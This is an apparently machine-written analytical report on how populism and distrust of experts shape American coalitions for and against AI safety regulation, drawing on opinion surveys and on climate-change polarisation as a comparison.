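# Populism, distrust of experts, and the coalitions behind AI safety policy

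## Populism, distrust of experts and the groups that want AI rules

Populism is the view that politics is a struggle between a good, unified people and a corrupt elite. In the United States, both supporters and opponents of regulating artificial intelligence (AI) make populist arguments. Supporters describe the owners of AI companies as oligarchs gambling with other people's lives, and opponents describe the researchers who warn of danger as a self-interested clique.

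In mid-September 2026, Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reported that Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a nationalist broadcaster who once advised President Donald Trump, had spoken at the same event to demand curbs on AI. The day before, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), Trump had dismissed the danger as a hoax. All three men spoke against an elite, which for Sanders and Bannon was the owners of the tech industry and for Trump was what Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, called an elite "expert" class.

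Hostility to elites does not determine which side a person takes on AI. People who resent billionaires and people who resent professors can both claim to speak for ordinary people, so it helps to have separate terms for what each group believes.

### Populism and distrust of experts

Most scholars of populism now work from a definition by the political scientist Cas Mudde. In *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004), Mudde described populism as an ideology that divides society into "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite" and holds that politics should express the people's general will. Elitists also divide society morally into the people and the elite, but they consider the elite better and want it to rule. Pluralists reject this division and see society as many groups that have legitimate interests and must compromise.

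In a lecture more than fifteen years later, Mudde stressed that the line between people and elite is a moral one. People belong to the elite because they have the wrong values, not because they have money or office. A billionaire president can therefore campaign against elites without contradicting himself. Sanders is a slightly awkward case, because much of his complaint about tech owners is that they are rich and powerful, and a socialist could say that without being a populist.

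Mudde also calls populism "thin-centred" because it contains little about what kind of society its followers want. Nearly all successful populists therefore take a fuller programme from elsewhere, usually some form of nativism or socialism, and tend to put that programme first. Mudde acknowledges that some scholars reject the definition. But because populists borrow different programmes, two who share an enemy can still want different AI laws.

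Anti-intellectualism is a general distrust of experts and intellectuals, which researchers measure separately from distrust of politicians or companies. In a passage that the podcast host Alex Aragona quotes, the political scientist Eric Merkley warns against treating it as a component of populism, though the two are connected. In *Anti-Intellectualism, Populism, and Motivated Resistance to Expert Consensus* (2020), Merkley found experimentally that populist rhetoric led people to draw on their distrust of experts when they then judged an expert consensus, even if the rhetoric had nothing directly to do with experts. A campaign against tech oligarchs might therefore reduce AI safety researchers' credibility somewhat, but this is a guess, because Merkley studied climate change, nuclear power, genetically modified food and water fluoridation rather than AI.

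Mede and Schäfer (2020), in *Science-related populism*, named a narrower form of populism in which the elite is academic and the dispute is over knowledge. Science-related populists think ordinary people's common sense should decide what gets researched (decision-making sovereignty) and what counts as true (truth-speaking sovereignty). Mede, Schäfer and colleagues (2022), in *Who supports science-related populism?*, count someone as a science-related populist only if they have a flattering view of ordinary people, have a low view of academics, and support both claims to sovereignty. Someone who thinks they know better than scientists but doesn't want to direct research budgets may therefore be anti-intellectual without being a science-related populist.

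By that standard, much of what looks like a populist attack on science in AI politics is not one. Mede and Schäfer exclude the research that corporations commissioned to cast doubt on findings about smoking or global warming, because those campaigns gave no authority to ordinary people. An industry campaign against AI safety researchers would fall outside the definition for the same reason. They also describe critics who accept the scientific method and object only that a corrupt research community has misapplied it. The complaint that donors have bought AI safety research is close to this, since it concerns money and motives and could come from someone who fully believes in science.

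In practice, people can easily distrust companies without distrusting scientists, as Bernie Sanders does. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by his Senate office, he refuses to leave the future to "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs". But The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that he had arranged for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, to brief senators privately, along with the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra.

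David Sacks, an investor and podcaster who has advised Trump on AI, has the opposite pattern. He wants AI companies to build quickly under few rules, and Basu reports that he blames the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. (His suspicion falls on one circle of experts and their backers, so it is not evidence of anti-intellectualism in the general sense.)

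Some people distrust both AI companies and warnings of an AI catastrophe. The investor Roger McNamee told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that companies began talking about the probability of a catastrophe because they had trillions of dollars to raise and needed their product to look revolutionary.

### AI safety policy and preemption

AI safety policy means rules meant to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI systems, known in the field as frontier models. Such rules might require developers to test models before release, report incidents or admit outside auditors. One example is New York's RAISE Act, the work of state assemblyman Alex Bores. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) describes the act as requiring new AI safety standards.

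Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is among the stricter proposals. It would outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place.

Many people who want AI rules want different ones. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that favours caution, told Woolf that the movement's concerns fall into "two big buckets", one for acute harms and one for existential and long-term risks. A parent who fears what a chatbot may tell a teenager is worried about an acute harm, and may never have heard of a frontier model, but can still be an ally in a vote.

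Preemption, the other term that recurs in these fights, means a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters because American states have passed AI rules while Congress has mostly stalled, so a federal law that cancelled the state rules without replacing them would leave companies with very few. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025 and dropped it. Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, say it told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Such an order leaves state laws in force but makes them expensive to keep.

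### Coalitions that block and coalitions that enact

A policy coalition is a set of people and organisations who share some beliefs about an issue and coordinate to influence government policy on it. The political scientist Paul Sabatier, who developed the best-known account of such coalitions with Hank Jenkins-Smith, sorted their beliefs by depth. In Weible and Nohrstedt's (2012) version, deep core beliefs concern basic values, policy core beliefs apply those values to one field, and secondary beliefs concern narrow particulars. In AI politics, the conviction that God made humans in his image would be a deep core belief, the view that government should restrain AI companies would be a policy core belief, and a preference for one auditing procedure over another would be a secondary belief. Sabatier expected allies to share policy core beliefs and bargain over the rest, though later studies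 disagree about how much allies need to share.

Sanders and Bannon fit this scheme oddly. Sanders is a socialist and Bannon a nationalist, so they differ at the deepest level. They agree at the middle level that public authority should restrain the companies, but they disagree again over means. Curi reports that Sanders wants a treaty with Beijing to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology. A gap that large is hard to call secondary, since Bannon's position follows fairly directly from his nationalism.

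How much such a gap matters depends on what the allies are trying to do. Groups in a blocking coalition need only agree to defeat a proposal, while those in an enacting coalition must agree on one text and supply the votes to pass it. The alliance that defeated the ten-year ban in July 2025 was a blocking coalition, and Woolf's account shows how little its members had to agree on. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted to save a child-protection law that her legislature had just passed. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas defended the powers of the states. Bannon objected to a decade without rules for "tech bros". If they had tried to write a national AI law together, their different reasons would have led them to favor different drafts.

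The industry usually has the easier task, because a company that wants no federal safety law only needs to block one. Preemption reverses this, because overriding state laws by statute requires the industry to get a majority in Congress to agree on a text, while its opponents only need to agree to oppose it.

Weible and Nohrstedt also mention the "devil shift", the tendency of people in a policy fight to see their opponents as more powerful and more wicked than they are. Anti-elite rhetoric is bound to encourage this, so either side's claims about the other's money and secret coordination deserve some skepticism.

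### The camps and the elites they blame

Safety researchers and their donors supply many of the technical ideas behind AI safety policy. Many of the donors belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds a large part of the field. This is the least populist of the camps, since its members are mostly experts asking politicians to listen to experts. When they blame anyone, it is usually the companies that resist any limit. Hornberger summed up the industry's attitude for Woolf as "any guardrails will slow us down".

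AI laboratories are on both sides of the debate over AI rules. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI echoed him. A year earlier, Woolf reports, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman joined Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others in pledging $200 million to two super PACs, campaign groups that may spend without limit, to oppose politicians sceptical of AI. Laboratories rarely attack an elite in their own name, but their political allies do. Josh Vlasto, spokesman for the industry super PAC Leading the Future, told Weigel that Bores was acting for the effective altruists.

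The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials, including Sacks, who are allied with the American right and want fast AI development with few rules. They blame the "doomers" and whoever funds them. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes them as the smallest of three groups on the right, though they have a lot of money and people at the top of government. Most elected Republicans belong to a large pro-business middle group, which usually sides with the tech right but could change sides.

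Nationalist populists, such as Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, oppose them. They blame tech owners, whom Bannon accuses of building "technofeudalism". Religious and family groups overlap with this camp and blame both Big Tech and its friends in the White House. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, complained to Weigel that Trump's main adviser on AI was a representative of Big Tech. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, made a much stronger religious objection, telling Woolf that building a mind greater than the human one was among the most blasphemous things a person could attempt. But the Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 said they wanted AI to develop responsibly and did not want it to slow down.

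On the left, Sanders and his allies blame billionaires and the politicians who serve them, and unions also blame employers who would replace workers with machines. More conventional Democrats now make similar arguments. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut told Weigel that the AI industry controls the Trump White House.

Data centre opponents are mostly local residents fighting the computing sites on which AI runs. They blame tech companies for higher electricity bills and strain on local resources. Nathan Sanders and Schneier found both progressives and Trump voters among them. Spotlight PA (2026) connects their anger to a wider distrust of Big Tech, citing a survey in which 7 percent of voters trusted tech chief executives to make decisions affecting their lives. Brookings describes the sites as a proxy for AI. But a resident who opposes a data centre may have no opinion about audits of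 frontier models. Even allies on data centres may disagree about the rest of AI policy. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) notes that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, and the progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez joined forces on the first statewide data centre moratorium but still have to reconcile their different approaches to AI.

### Why the evidence is mainly American

Most of the evidence on these alliances comes from the United States. Many of the leading AI companies are there, and so are the fights over preemption, which can arise only where states and a national government both make law. Mede and colleagues note that earlier research on criticism of scientific expertise also dealt almost only with Western populations, primarily Americans. Their own Swiss survey found that only a minority held science-related populist attitudes.

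People outside the United States share these grievances. *Artificial Debates*, a blog on AI and social science, cites a survey of nearly 3,000 British adults in which 85 percent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 68 percent thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. The coalitions may be harder to form in Europe. Mudde put the average vote for populist parties in the European Union and Britain at about a quarter in national elections up to 2020, so many European populists have parties of their own. American populists mostly work inside two big parties, and when populists like Sanders and Bannon agree on an issue, each is at odds with colleagues on his own side.

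## What surveys show about distrust, party and support for AI rules

Sanders and Bannon attack the same tech owners, but their followers may not think alike. Researchers have surveyed people about populism and distrust of experts for more than a decade, and since 2023 several teams have asked the public whether it trusts AI companies and wants limits on AI. Hardly any of this research covers both subjects, so populists' views on AI safety policy have to be inferred from separate surveys.

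### How answers become a populism score

The political scientists Agnes Akkerman, Cas Mudde and Andrej Zaslove published one of the most widely used populism scales in *How Populist Are the People?* (2014). People say how far they agree with six statements, including that the people, and not politicians, should make the most important policy decisions, and that political compromise is really just selling out. In the simplest scoring method, researchers average the six answers.

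The scale suits AI politics rather badly because its questions about the elite are about politicians. A voter who thinks tech billionaires run the country but is delighted with the president might score fairly low. Similarly, in countries where populist parties are in power, researchers have found that people with higher scores were less likely to vote for those parties.

Mede and colleagues instead used a scale focused on the academic elite. It has eight statements, two for each of the four parts of science-related populism, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Examples include that "ordinary people are of good and honest character" and that scientists are only out for themselves. Others are that the people should have influence over scientists' work and that we should rely more on common sense.

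The researchers average each pair of answers and take the lowest of the four averages as the person's score. Suppose someone averages 5 on ordinary people, 5 on common sense, 4 on influence over research and 2 on whether scientists are selfish. That person scores 2, even though the mean is 4, which looks strongly populist, because someone who thinks scientists are mostly honest does not see them as a corrupt elite. *When the Whole Is Greater than the Sum of Its Parts* makes the same case about political populism, using five scales in 12 countries to show that common scoring methods can contradict the definition they are meant to follow.

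The scoring method matters a good deal. Mede and colleagues surveyed 1,050 people in Switzerland by telephone in 2019, and only 2.8 percent scored 4 or more. The average score was 2.22, but it rose to 3.02 when the researchers averaged all eight answers instead.

Swiss respondents were more willing to praise ordinary people (3.29 on average) and to put common sense above scientific studies (3.16) than to call scientists corrupt (2.77). If Americans are similar, the accusation that AI safety researchers are a self-serving clique relies on the least popular part of the outlook. But people may find it easier to believe this of one small field with rich donors than of scientists in general.

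Science-related populists in the Swiss survey were not reliably further left or right than other respondents. They knew somewhat less about science but were slightly more interested in it.

### Distrust of elites with and without distrust of experts

Some of the best-known evidence that there is more than one kind of American populist comes from the 2016 presidential primaries. In *Rise of the Trumpenvolk* (2016), the political scientists Eric Oliver and Wendy Rahn measured anti-elitism, roughly the feeling that the rich and powerful have rigged politics, separately from mistrust of experts. Supporters of Trump and of Sanders were both strongly anti-elitist. Trump's supporters also mistrusted experts and identified strongly with the nation, while Sanders's supporters were less hostile to experts. That would help explain why Sanders can invite Geoffrey Hinton to brief senators without puzzling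 his own voters. The survey is ten years old, though, and both men have gained and lost followers since.

Merkley found that people who mistrust experts were more likely to reject positions on which scientists agree, on subjects such as nuclear power. He used data from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and from 3,600 Americans he recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The link was stronger among people who took more interest in politics, so the pattern does not come mainly from people who pay no attention.

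Merkley then ran an experiment in which respondents learned what experts agreed on. Those with high levels of anti-intellectualism became more opposed to the experts' position. The respondents were Mechanical Turk workers, who are not a cross-section of the country, so the experiment is better evidence that this reaction occurs than of how common it is among Americans.

*Do Populists Listen to Expertise* (2025) found that stronger arguments swayed populists and non-populists about equally, so populists as a group may be open to persuasion. Populists were more likely to think expert advice was badly reasoned and politically biased, and those two judgments accounted for nearly all of their lower willingness to accept it.

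The two results are compatible. Merkley sorted people by their distrust of experts, and many populists don't distrust experts. He also told people about an expert consensus, which gives sceptics nothing to weigh except the experts' authority. An AI safety campaigner facing a populist audience would probably do better with a good argument than with a long list of eminent signatories.

Cologna and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people and found that in most countries most people trusted scientists, so no one should assume that most of the audience is hostile. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. The survey also included the science-related populism scale, according to *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, which documents the data. Researchers can use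 it to compare populism about science with views on climate change in dozens of countries, but they have no comparable data for AI safety.

### Trust in government and trust in AI companies

The closest substitute is research on trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyses the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults from mid-2023. The paper measures support for two policies on a scale from 1 to 7. For slowing AI down, respondents rated statements about public campaigns and government regulation. For banning AI, they rated bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train such AI, and on sentient machines.

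Average support was 4.79 for slowing AI and 4.71 for banning it, both above the neutral midpoint of 4. Support was nearly as high for a ban even though it is a far more drastic policy.

Bullock and colleagues then estimated how support varied with trust among people alike in age, income, politics and other characteristics. They reported the results in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the average. People one standard deviation higher in trust in government were 0.23 standard deviations higher in support for slowing AI and 0.20 higher in support for bans. The same increase in trust in AI companies was associated with 0.27 less support for slowing AI and 0.11 less for bans. The differences were largest for trust in the technology itself, with 0.37 less support for slowing AI and 0.39 less for bans.

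Americans who said they trusted governments on AI were less likely to support slowing it down (a correlation of −0.28), because they usually trusted AI companies and AI technology too, and trusting people tend to be relaxed about AI. But among people who trusted the companies and the technology equally, those with more trust in governments were more likely to support limits.

The measure of "trust in government" is also somewhat ambiguous, because Bullock and colleagues averaged answers to one question about trust with answers to two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Someone can believe that officials are corrupt and still believe they have the power to shut down a data centre. When the researchers used only the trust question, the effect fell to 0.09 for both policies.

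Suppose a respondent's trust in both the government and AI companies is one standard deviation below average, and she is average in every other respect. Her distrust of companies adds 0.27 to her expected support for slowing AI, and her distrust of government subtracts 0.23. That leaves her 0.04 above average, which is less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Her expected support for bans is slightly below average. The table adds up Bullock and colleagues' estimates for her and for some comparison respondents.

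| Respondent (average in all other respects) | Expected support for slowing AI | Expected support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusts companies | +0.27 | +0.11 |
| Distrusts government | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| Distrusts both | +0.04 | −0.09 |
| Distrusts companies, trusts government | +0.50 | +0.31 |
| Distrusts government, companies and AI technology | +0.41 | +0.30 |

*Differences from the average American, in standard deviations. "Distrusts" and "trusts" mean one standard deviation below and above average.*

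The last row is probably the most realistic for a thoroughly distrustful person, since people who distrust the companies usually also distrust the technology. In that case, her support for limits comes mostly from her view of AI, because the effects of her two grievances against institutions nearly cancel out.

Fear of AI predicts support for restricting it more strongly than any kind of trust does. When Bullock and colleagues added perceived risk to the analysis, a person one standard deviation more worried scored 0.49 higher on support for slowing AI and 0.59 higher on support for bans. The effects of trust shrank, and trust in companies no longer had a significant effect on support for bans. Some of this is close to self-evident, because a person who expects AI to harm future generations will naturally want less of it. The researchers also had only a single survey from one point in time,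 so they could not show that fear or distrust causes anyone to support a policy.

The respondent's distrust also doesn't show which rules she would accept. She might oppose a federal licensing agency because she expects regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the firms it is meant to restrain. She might prefer to let injured families sue because she trusts a jury more than an agency. She might like a flat ban because it leaves officials little discretion. Or she might decide that nobody will enforce any rule and stop listening. The AIMS questions on slowing and banning AI did not ask her to choose among these options, and a senator counting votes for a particular bill would need to know her choice.

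She may not be a populist, either. People can distrust both institutions because they have read a lot of regulatory history, without believing in a pure people or a corrupt elite. No published study seems to have given the same people both a populism scale and questions about AI safety policy. *Artificial Debates* describes a group of Britons labelled "Alarmed Populists", of whom 97 percent are concerned about AI and 89 percent think it is moving too fast. But the blog gives no populism scores for them, so the label is weak evidence about how populism relates to fear of AI.

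### Why a newer survey found no effect of trust

A much larger survey casts doubt on whether trust matters for support for AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 14,239 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Brazil, India, South Africa and China in December 2025. Neither trust in government, trust in technology firms nor left-right ideology predicted whether people thought AI requires regulation. As in the AIMS survey, people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation.

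The conflict with the AIMS results may be smaller than it looks. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing AI down or banning it, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked only whether AI requires regulation. A distrustful person and a trusting person can both say yes, the first hoping for a ban and the second for a light code of conduct. Lundgren and Tallberg also pooled responses from seven countries with very different governments, and trusting China's government does not mean the same thing as trusting Germany's.

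In their second exercise, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals on AI at work, in policing or in war. The researchers randomly varied whether the proposals put safety or innovation first, whether governments or firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let them estimate how much each feature changed people's choices.

Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, about four times the gap on either of the other two questions. In a choice between two proposals, that is roughly 56 percent to 44, a clear preference, though many people still picked the proposal that put innovation first. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety, and they preferred government authority to self-regulation by firms. They had no clear preference between national and international rules, which suggests that few of them have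 strong feelings about the treaty with Beijing that Sanders wants.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people of high and low social position. Respondents with high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job favoured safety less strongly than everyone else, and government authority more strongly. This counts against the claim that safety is a preoccupation of the elite. It is also a slight problem for campaigners who want a new federal regulator, because government authority appealed more to this group than to others. However, the comparison was exploratory, and the proposals concerned work, policing and war, not audits of frontier models.

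Ideology does seem to matter in some places. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's political alignment and on whether they thought the European Union's proposed AI regulation was adequate, too strict or not strict enough. Germans had a specific proposal to consider, even if many had barely heard of it, while Americans answering a general question about AI regulation could each have different laws in mind.

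### Who people think will win and lose

Many people encounter AI at work, and what they expect to happen there affects the policies they want. In November 2023, a team that included the political scientists Sophie Borwein and Beatrice Magistro surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about AI's economic effects. They asked, for instance, whether AI would replace workers or complement them, and whether it would raise or lower prices. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, their paper on the results, used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by patterns in their answers.

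The method produced four groups. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) calls them Complementers, who see AI as a tool that enhances people's abilities; Substituters, who think it will replace workers; Skeptics, who doubt its promised impacts; and Uncertains. Substituters were significantly more likely than others to favour heavy AI regulation, taxes on automation and limits on immigration. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* reports that Complementers preferred retraining programmes and wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay a worker loses by moving to a lower-paid job.

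Substituters prefer a combination of policies that is unusual in American party politics. Unions and the left are more likely to call for a tax on automation, and the nationalist right is more likely to call for immigration limits. A person who fears being replaced may see both as ways to protect the same job. Sanders can appeal to such a person with the automation tax, and Bannon can do so with immigration limits.

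The researchers expect these differences to become partisan. They found that beliefs about who would win and lose from AI already divided voters along party lines. In *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) reports their conclusion that politicians could easily exploit the division. But the survey is three years old, and beliefs about wages and prices differ from views on AI safety policy. Someone who is sure that AI will take their job may never have considered whether people could lose control of it.

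### Republicans, Democrats and the experts

Republican and Democratic voters still appeared to hold similar views on AI regulation in general in 2026. The Verge's *AI backlash is coming for elections* cites an Ipsos poll from early that year in which more than 60 percent of both Republicans and Democrats agreed that government should regulate AI for economic stability and public safety. Similar shares wanted development to slow down. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) also concluded that AI is not a polarised issue, though it found some differences between the parties.

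In the older AIMS survey, conservatives were slightly more supportive of bans on advanced AI than liberals were, and the two groups did not differ in their support for slowing AI down. One of the bans was on sentient machines, and a religious conservative might well support that ban for reasons that have little to do with government's role in the economy.

This agreement seems to conflict with the finding that beliefs about AI divide voters by party. The most likely explanation is that people in both parties accept the word "regulate" but disagree about what the problem is and how to fix it. The 60 percent would include both a Republican who wants to keep chatbots away from children and a Democrat who wants to tax companies that replace their staff with AI.

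Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in February that most voters wanted to go slow on AI and distrusted business, and that they trusted neither party with it. Democratic leaders were as divided as Republican ones, with Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania much friendlier to AI than Sanders.

That left room for a party cue, in which a party's leaders signal to their own voters, or to their opponents' voters, which side of an issue is theirs. The Ipsos poll came months before Trump dismissed the danger of AI as a hoax, so it does not measure how Republicans responded to him.

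Expert opinion on AI does not give voters the kind of signal that Merkley studied. *Artificial Debates* quotes a Pew Research Center study that asked AI experts and the American public the same questions. Among the experts, 47 percent were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11 percent of the public, and 76 percent expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. Pew surveyed AI experts in general, many of whom build or study AI for a living, and only a small part of that group are safety researchers.

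Experts are more alarmed about climate change than much of the public, so people who distrust experts have a reason to resist regulation. On AI, however, the typical expert is less worried than the typical voter. A person who distrusts AI experts may be rejecting their reassurance, and could end up wanting stricter rules. But the same person might also dismiss a safety researcher's warning because it comes from the same profession. Nobody has run Merkley's experiment on AI, so it is unclear which reaction is more common.

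The questions that *Artificial Debates* quotes are also about excitement and personal benefit, which are different from views on rules. An engineer can be excited about AI, expect to benefit from it, and still want outside auditors to check the most capable systems before release.

*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and found that the two groups differed systematically in how they expected AI to affect firms, consumers and workers. A populist could use that result to argue that elected officials are out of touch, but it does not show whose expectations are more accurate.

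### How much voters care, and how wording changes the answers

Majority support for AI regulation helps its advocates less if those voters are thinking about other issues on election day. In a poll by the political magazine The Argument, AI had low salience, meaning that voters gave it little weight compared with other issues. Only 6 percent put it among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters believed that AI could drive humanity extinct but did not rank it as an important issue.

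Those voters are less irrational than they sound. Many people who think nuclear war is possible still vote on grocery prices, because they can see the prices and do not expect their vote to affect whether a war happens. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, argued that the danger from AI stays theoretical for people until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Until then, a politician who ignores the majority on AI risks little, and voters with weakly held views may adopt their party's position once it has one.

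Low salience also makes answers sensitive to question wording. The AIMS survey included one statement supporting government regulation that slows AI and another opposing it. Agreement averaged 4.90 out of 7 for the first and 3.40 for the second. If people had answered consistently, the second average would have been 3.10. Some respondents evidently agreed with both, so a poll that used only the first would have slightly overstated support.

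A larger problem is that people have different things in mind when they hear "AI". *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes respondents who answered the same question on the same day and reached opposite conclusions. Those who thought of tools they use themselves, such as a chatbot that helps with drafts, judged AI useful, while those who thought of society as a whole worried about jobs. The same person could give either answer, depending on what she had been doing earlier that day.

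Survey results also depend on which answers people can choose. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked Americans about "expert-level" AI. A majority said either that nobody should ever develop it or that developers should first confirm that they can control it and make it safe. The institute counts both groups as "not bought in". Fewer than one in ten respondents wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as fast as possible. But people who would allow the technology after testing want different laws from those who would never allow it, and might vote against a ban.

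Fixed survey answers can also hide how strongly people feel. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) let voters add comments to a survey on AI. Dozens were negative and very few were positive. One parent wrote that ChatGPT had turned their teenage daughter against her family. People who bother to comment are often the angriest, and the institute, which favours tighter rules, did not formally code the comments. Still, a poll that offered only "support" or "oppose" would have recorded this parent as supporting AI regulation and missed the complaint about what a chatbot had said to a child.

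## Climate politics: how party leaders turned expert warnings into a partisan issue

Voters without a firm view often adopt one from politicians, and many Americans seem to have done so on climate change. NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) reports that three-quarters of Democrats blame human activity for global warming, compared with 21 percent of Republicans. The parties' voters were much closer together in the 1990s.

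The usual account begins with scientists warning of a danger that neither party yet treats as its own issue. Leaders of one party then take up the warning and propose laws, and supporters of the other party conclude that the issue belongs to their opponents. Politicians in that second party who still want to act attract primary challengers, so they stop speaking up or lose their seats. Its voters then hear the warning mostly from people they dislike, and they come to doubt the scientists too. The evidence is better for some of these steps than for others.

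### How Republican voters learned whose issue it was

Republican doubt about climate science developed over time. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that in the 1990s, conservatives who followed politics were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. If conservative values or dislike of professors were enough to produce climate scepticism, those conservatives should already have been sceptics.

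The best-known politician to take up the warning was Al Gore, the Democratic vice-president who lost the 2000 presidential election. His film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. The following year the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, called the evidence for warming "unequivocal", and Gore and the panel shared the Nobel Peace Prize. By 2008 public concern had reached levels not seen since the late 1990s (Dunlap and colleagues, 2016, *Partisan Polarization Widens in the U.S.*). So a partisan messenger seems to have helped at first, at least judging by the national average.

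The averages hid a growing split between the parties. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party identification had become a stronger predictor of environmental concern, especially about global warming. People seemed to divide by party only as they acquired information and learned where political leaders stood. That fits the idea that voters take cues from their party's leaders, though three polls ten years apart can't show whether voters followed leaders or the reverse.

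Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested the order of events more directly. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 into a measure of climate scepticism over time, and used software to count the political messages in news coverage over the same years. Scepticism, including among Republicans, moved with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. Republican voters appear to have reacted against Democratic politicians who endorsed the science.

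This kind of evidence can't easily isolate the effect of cues, because Democrats talk most about climate change when Congress is debating a climate bill, which is also when industry groups and conservative broadcasters attack the bill most. To address this, Merkley and Stecula added an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, and it supported the view that the cues were a cause. But showing that a cue changes survey answers doesn't establish how much of twenty years' change came from cues.

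A rival account blames an organised denial campaign, in which companies and conservative think tanks paid to spread doubt about the science. *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018), an earlier paper by Merkley and Stecula, examined this account by analysing more than 8,000 news stories. The stories gave climate sceptics little attention. Democratic messages were common and consistently favoured action, while Republican messages were fewer and for a long time ambiguous. This is decent evidence that ordinary voters did not get their doubts from sceptical scientists in the news. It is weaker evidence that the denial campaign failed, because a campaign aimed at Republican politicians and donors would barely show up in news stories.

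Tesler puts more weight on what conservative leaders said. Among conservatives, exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of doubt about climate change, but it had no influence on doubt about evolution, which scientists accept just as firmly. He also compared countries and found that interest in politics predicted both conservatives' scepticism and liberals' belief only in the United States. The results of his survey experiment suggest that Americans would be less sceptical of man-made warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that a growing consensus in Congress about evolution would not change Americans' views on evolution.

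These findings conflict less than they seem to. While Republican leaders said little about climate change, Republican voters had cues mainly from Gore. Once those leaders began attacking the science, voters had cues from their own side as well. But the findings suggest different strategies for campaigners. If endorsement by opposing leaders turns voters against an issue, campaigners should keep it from becoming associated with one party's leaders. If silence or denial by the voters' own leaders does so, campaigners should focus on recruiting those leaders. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland offer some support for recruiting in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*. They showed 1,850 people an appeal about climate change, varied its stated source, and found that crediting Republican or military leaders could strengthen its effect.

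Not everyone takes their views from a party, though. Knollenborg and Sommer (2023), in *Diverging Beliefs on Climate Change and Climate Policy*, tracked Germans who switched their support to the AfD, a far-right party hostile to climate policy. Their views on climate hardly changed when they switched, so the party may have attracted people who were already sceptical. But the study covered a short period, and voters could have absorbed the AfD's position before deciding to support it. The econometrician Jan Magnus and his co-authors found that social pressure shaped American opinion on climate change much more than the media did. Party cues could still start a shift in opinion, with friends and relatives doing most of the persuading afterwards.

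### Whether populists are sceptical anyway

If populists already regard climate policy as an elite project, party leaders might deserve less of the blame. Britain is a good place to test this, because its main parties did not openly deny climate change and its voters were much less divided by party. *The role of populist attitudes in explaining climate change skepticism* (Huber, 2020) used answers that about 4,100 people gave to the British Election Study in April and May 2016.

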